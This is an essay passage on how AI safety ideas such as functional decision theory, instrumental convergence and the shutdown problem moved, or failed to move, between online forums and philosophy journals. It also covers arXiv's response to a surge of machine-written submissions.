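The alignment community decides what to take seriously through more than votes and comments. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in existential risk and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, have formed a single community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. It recruits and trains members through forums and career advice, and develops its ideas through forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Funding, notably from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried in 2022, before his company went bankrupt, has helped it grow.

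Several papers in the special issue fit this description. Thornley's theorems began as a prize entry, and the grant behind the fellowship came from a funder already concerned about AI risk. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein wrote another of their forum posts for a contest run by the same funder. But Ahmed and colleagues explain how people come to share beliefs and leave open whether those beliefs are true. University departments also hire, fund and reward people who work on approved questions.

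On LessWrong, a post sharing the paper's abstract and introduction drew three comments, none of which discussed the argument. One reader found the introduction hard to follow and could not see its main point, the poster explained that they were not an author, and the third comment was about formatting. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a milder version of the same complaint, arguing that researchers worried about AI escaped some of academia's faults by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths.

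Thorstad has criticised effective altruists on his blog, *Reflective Altruism*, for relying heavily on reports and posts that are not peer reviewed. The history of instrumental convergence only partly supports his criticism. Bostrom's 2012 paper was peer reviewed, but it took twelve years for a journal to publish Gallow's detailed criticism of how the paper moves from what is useful to agents to what they will do. Referees also accepted the theorems about power, but checking a proof does not control what readers will infer from it.

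### Machine-written papers

Forums and journals both depend on people having time to read, and AI has made papers much easier to write. On 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more thin papers on narrow topics.

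This is a problem for the system that Heesen and Bright recommended in 2021. They pointed to mathematics and physics, where researchers already treat posting a paper online as publishing it. That works if authors hold back papers that aren't ready and readers can find the good ones. With tens of thousands of papers a month, somebody has to limit or sort them before most readers see them. arXiv's moderators now do some of the gatekeeping that the proposal would have taken away from editors, and LessWrong's moderators do the same when they screen new users and reject unlabelled machine-written text.

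Language models may also remove a signal that referees have relied on. A confusing paper used to be a fairly good sign that its author had not thought the argument through or read the literature. An author can now get clear prose and a list of references from a model in minutes, so editors will have to spend more of their limited time on the argument itself. The same tools could help an outsider with a good idea and little patience for academic writing, which is how Dai described himself in 2009.

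### Why the ideas had trouble in philosophy

The cases give little evidence that referees rejected the ideas because their authors had no academic standing, as some forum readers suspect. Schwarz said that editors had rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's paper mainly for its presentation, and MIRI researchers without posts in philosophy departments had work accepted by a logic journal and refereed conferences. Anonymous review also makes it harder for referees to judge authors by their credentials, though referees can still recognize a well-known forum theory.

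Outsider status had more effect on whether anyone submitted a paper at all. Heesen and Bright describe how academics work for credit, such as citations and prestigious publications, because their careers depend on it. Yudkowsky and Dai had no academic careers to advance. Yudkowsky already had readers and an institute, and Dai found academic writing tedious, so neither had much reason to spend years on revisions. A philosopher who came across their posts had little reason to work through them either. Levy (2023), in *Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review*, argues that readers can reasonably let a text's author and venue affect how they assess it. On that view, a busy decision theorist had some reason to skip a 111-page report from an unfamiliar institute.

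Poor exposition accounts for some of the trouble. Schwarz complained about it, and forum readers had said much the same about Yudkowsky's 2010 report. Levinstein and Soares then published a clearer paper in The Journal of Philosophy. But they also left out updatelessness and the cases where FDT's advice is hardest to accept, so we cannot tell how much the clearer writing helped. Standards of clarity also differ between forums and journals. A forum reader found the presentation of one of Thornley's results hard to follow, while referees at Philosophical Studies recommended a paper built around that result.

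The two groups may also have been asking different questions. Yudkowsky wanted a rule that an AI would keep when it could rewrite itself, whereas most decision theorists want to know which act is rational for a person in a given situation. MacAskill and Schwarz both thought that much of the disagreement over FDT came from conflating these questions. The history of the shutdown problem fits this explanation well. Philosophers published almost nothing on it for thirteen years, and then three articles appeared in one special issue whose editors had asked for papers on AI safety. However, the fellowship money and the surge of public interest in AI after ChatGPT's release came at about the same time, and either could have led to the articles without any change in which questions philosophers thought worth asking.

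The explanation works less well for decision theory. Philosophers had been arguing about Newcomb's problem for forty years when Yudkowsky posted his theory, and "Cheating Death in Damascus" addresses their question in their terms. The paper still persuaded few of them. The simplest explanation is that critics found real faults. Functional decision theory has no agreed account of reasoning from mathematical falsehoods or of when two systems run the same algorithm, and its supporters admit both gaps.

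Errors in the claims cannot explain the delays, because sound criticism of them took just as long to reach journals. Shah's 2018 objection to coherence arguments did not appear in a journal until Bales's article five years later, even though James Dreier had already published most of the objection's technical content.
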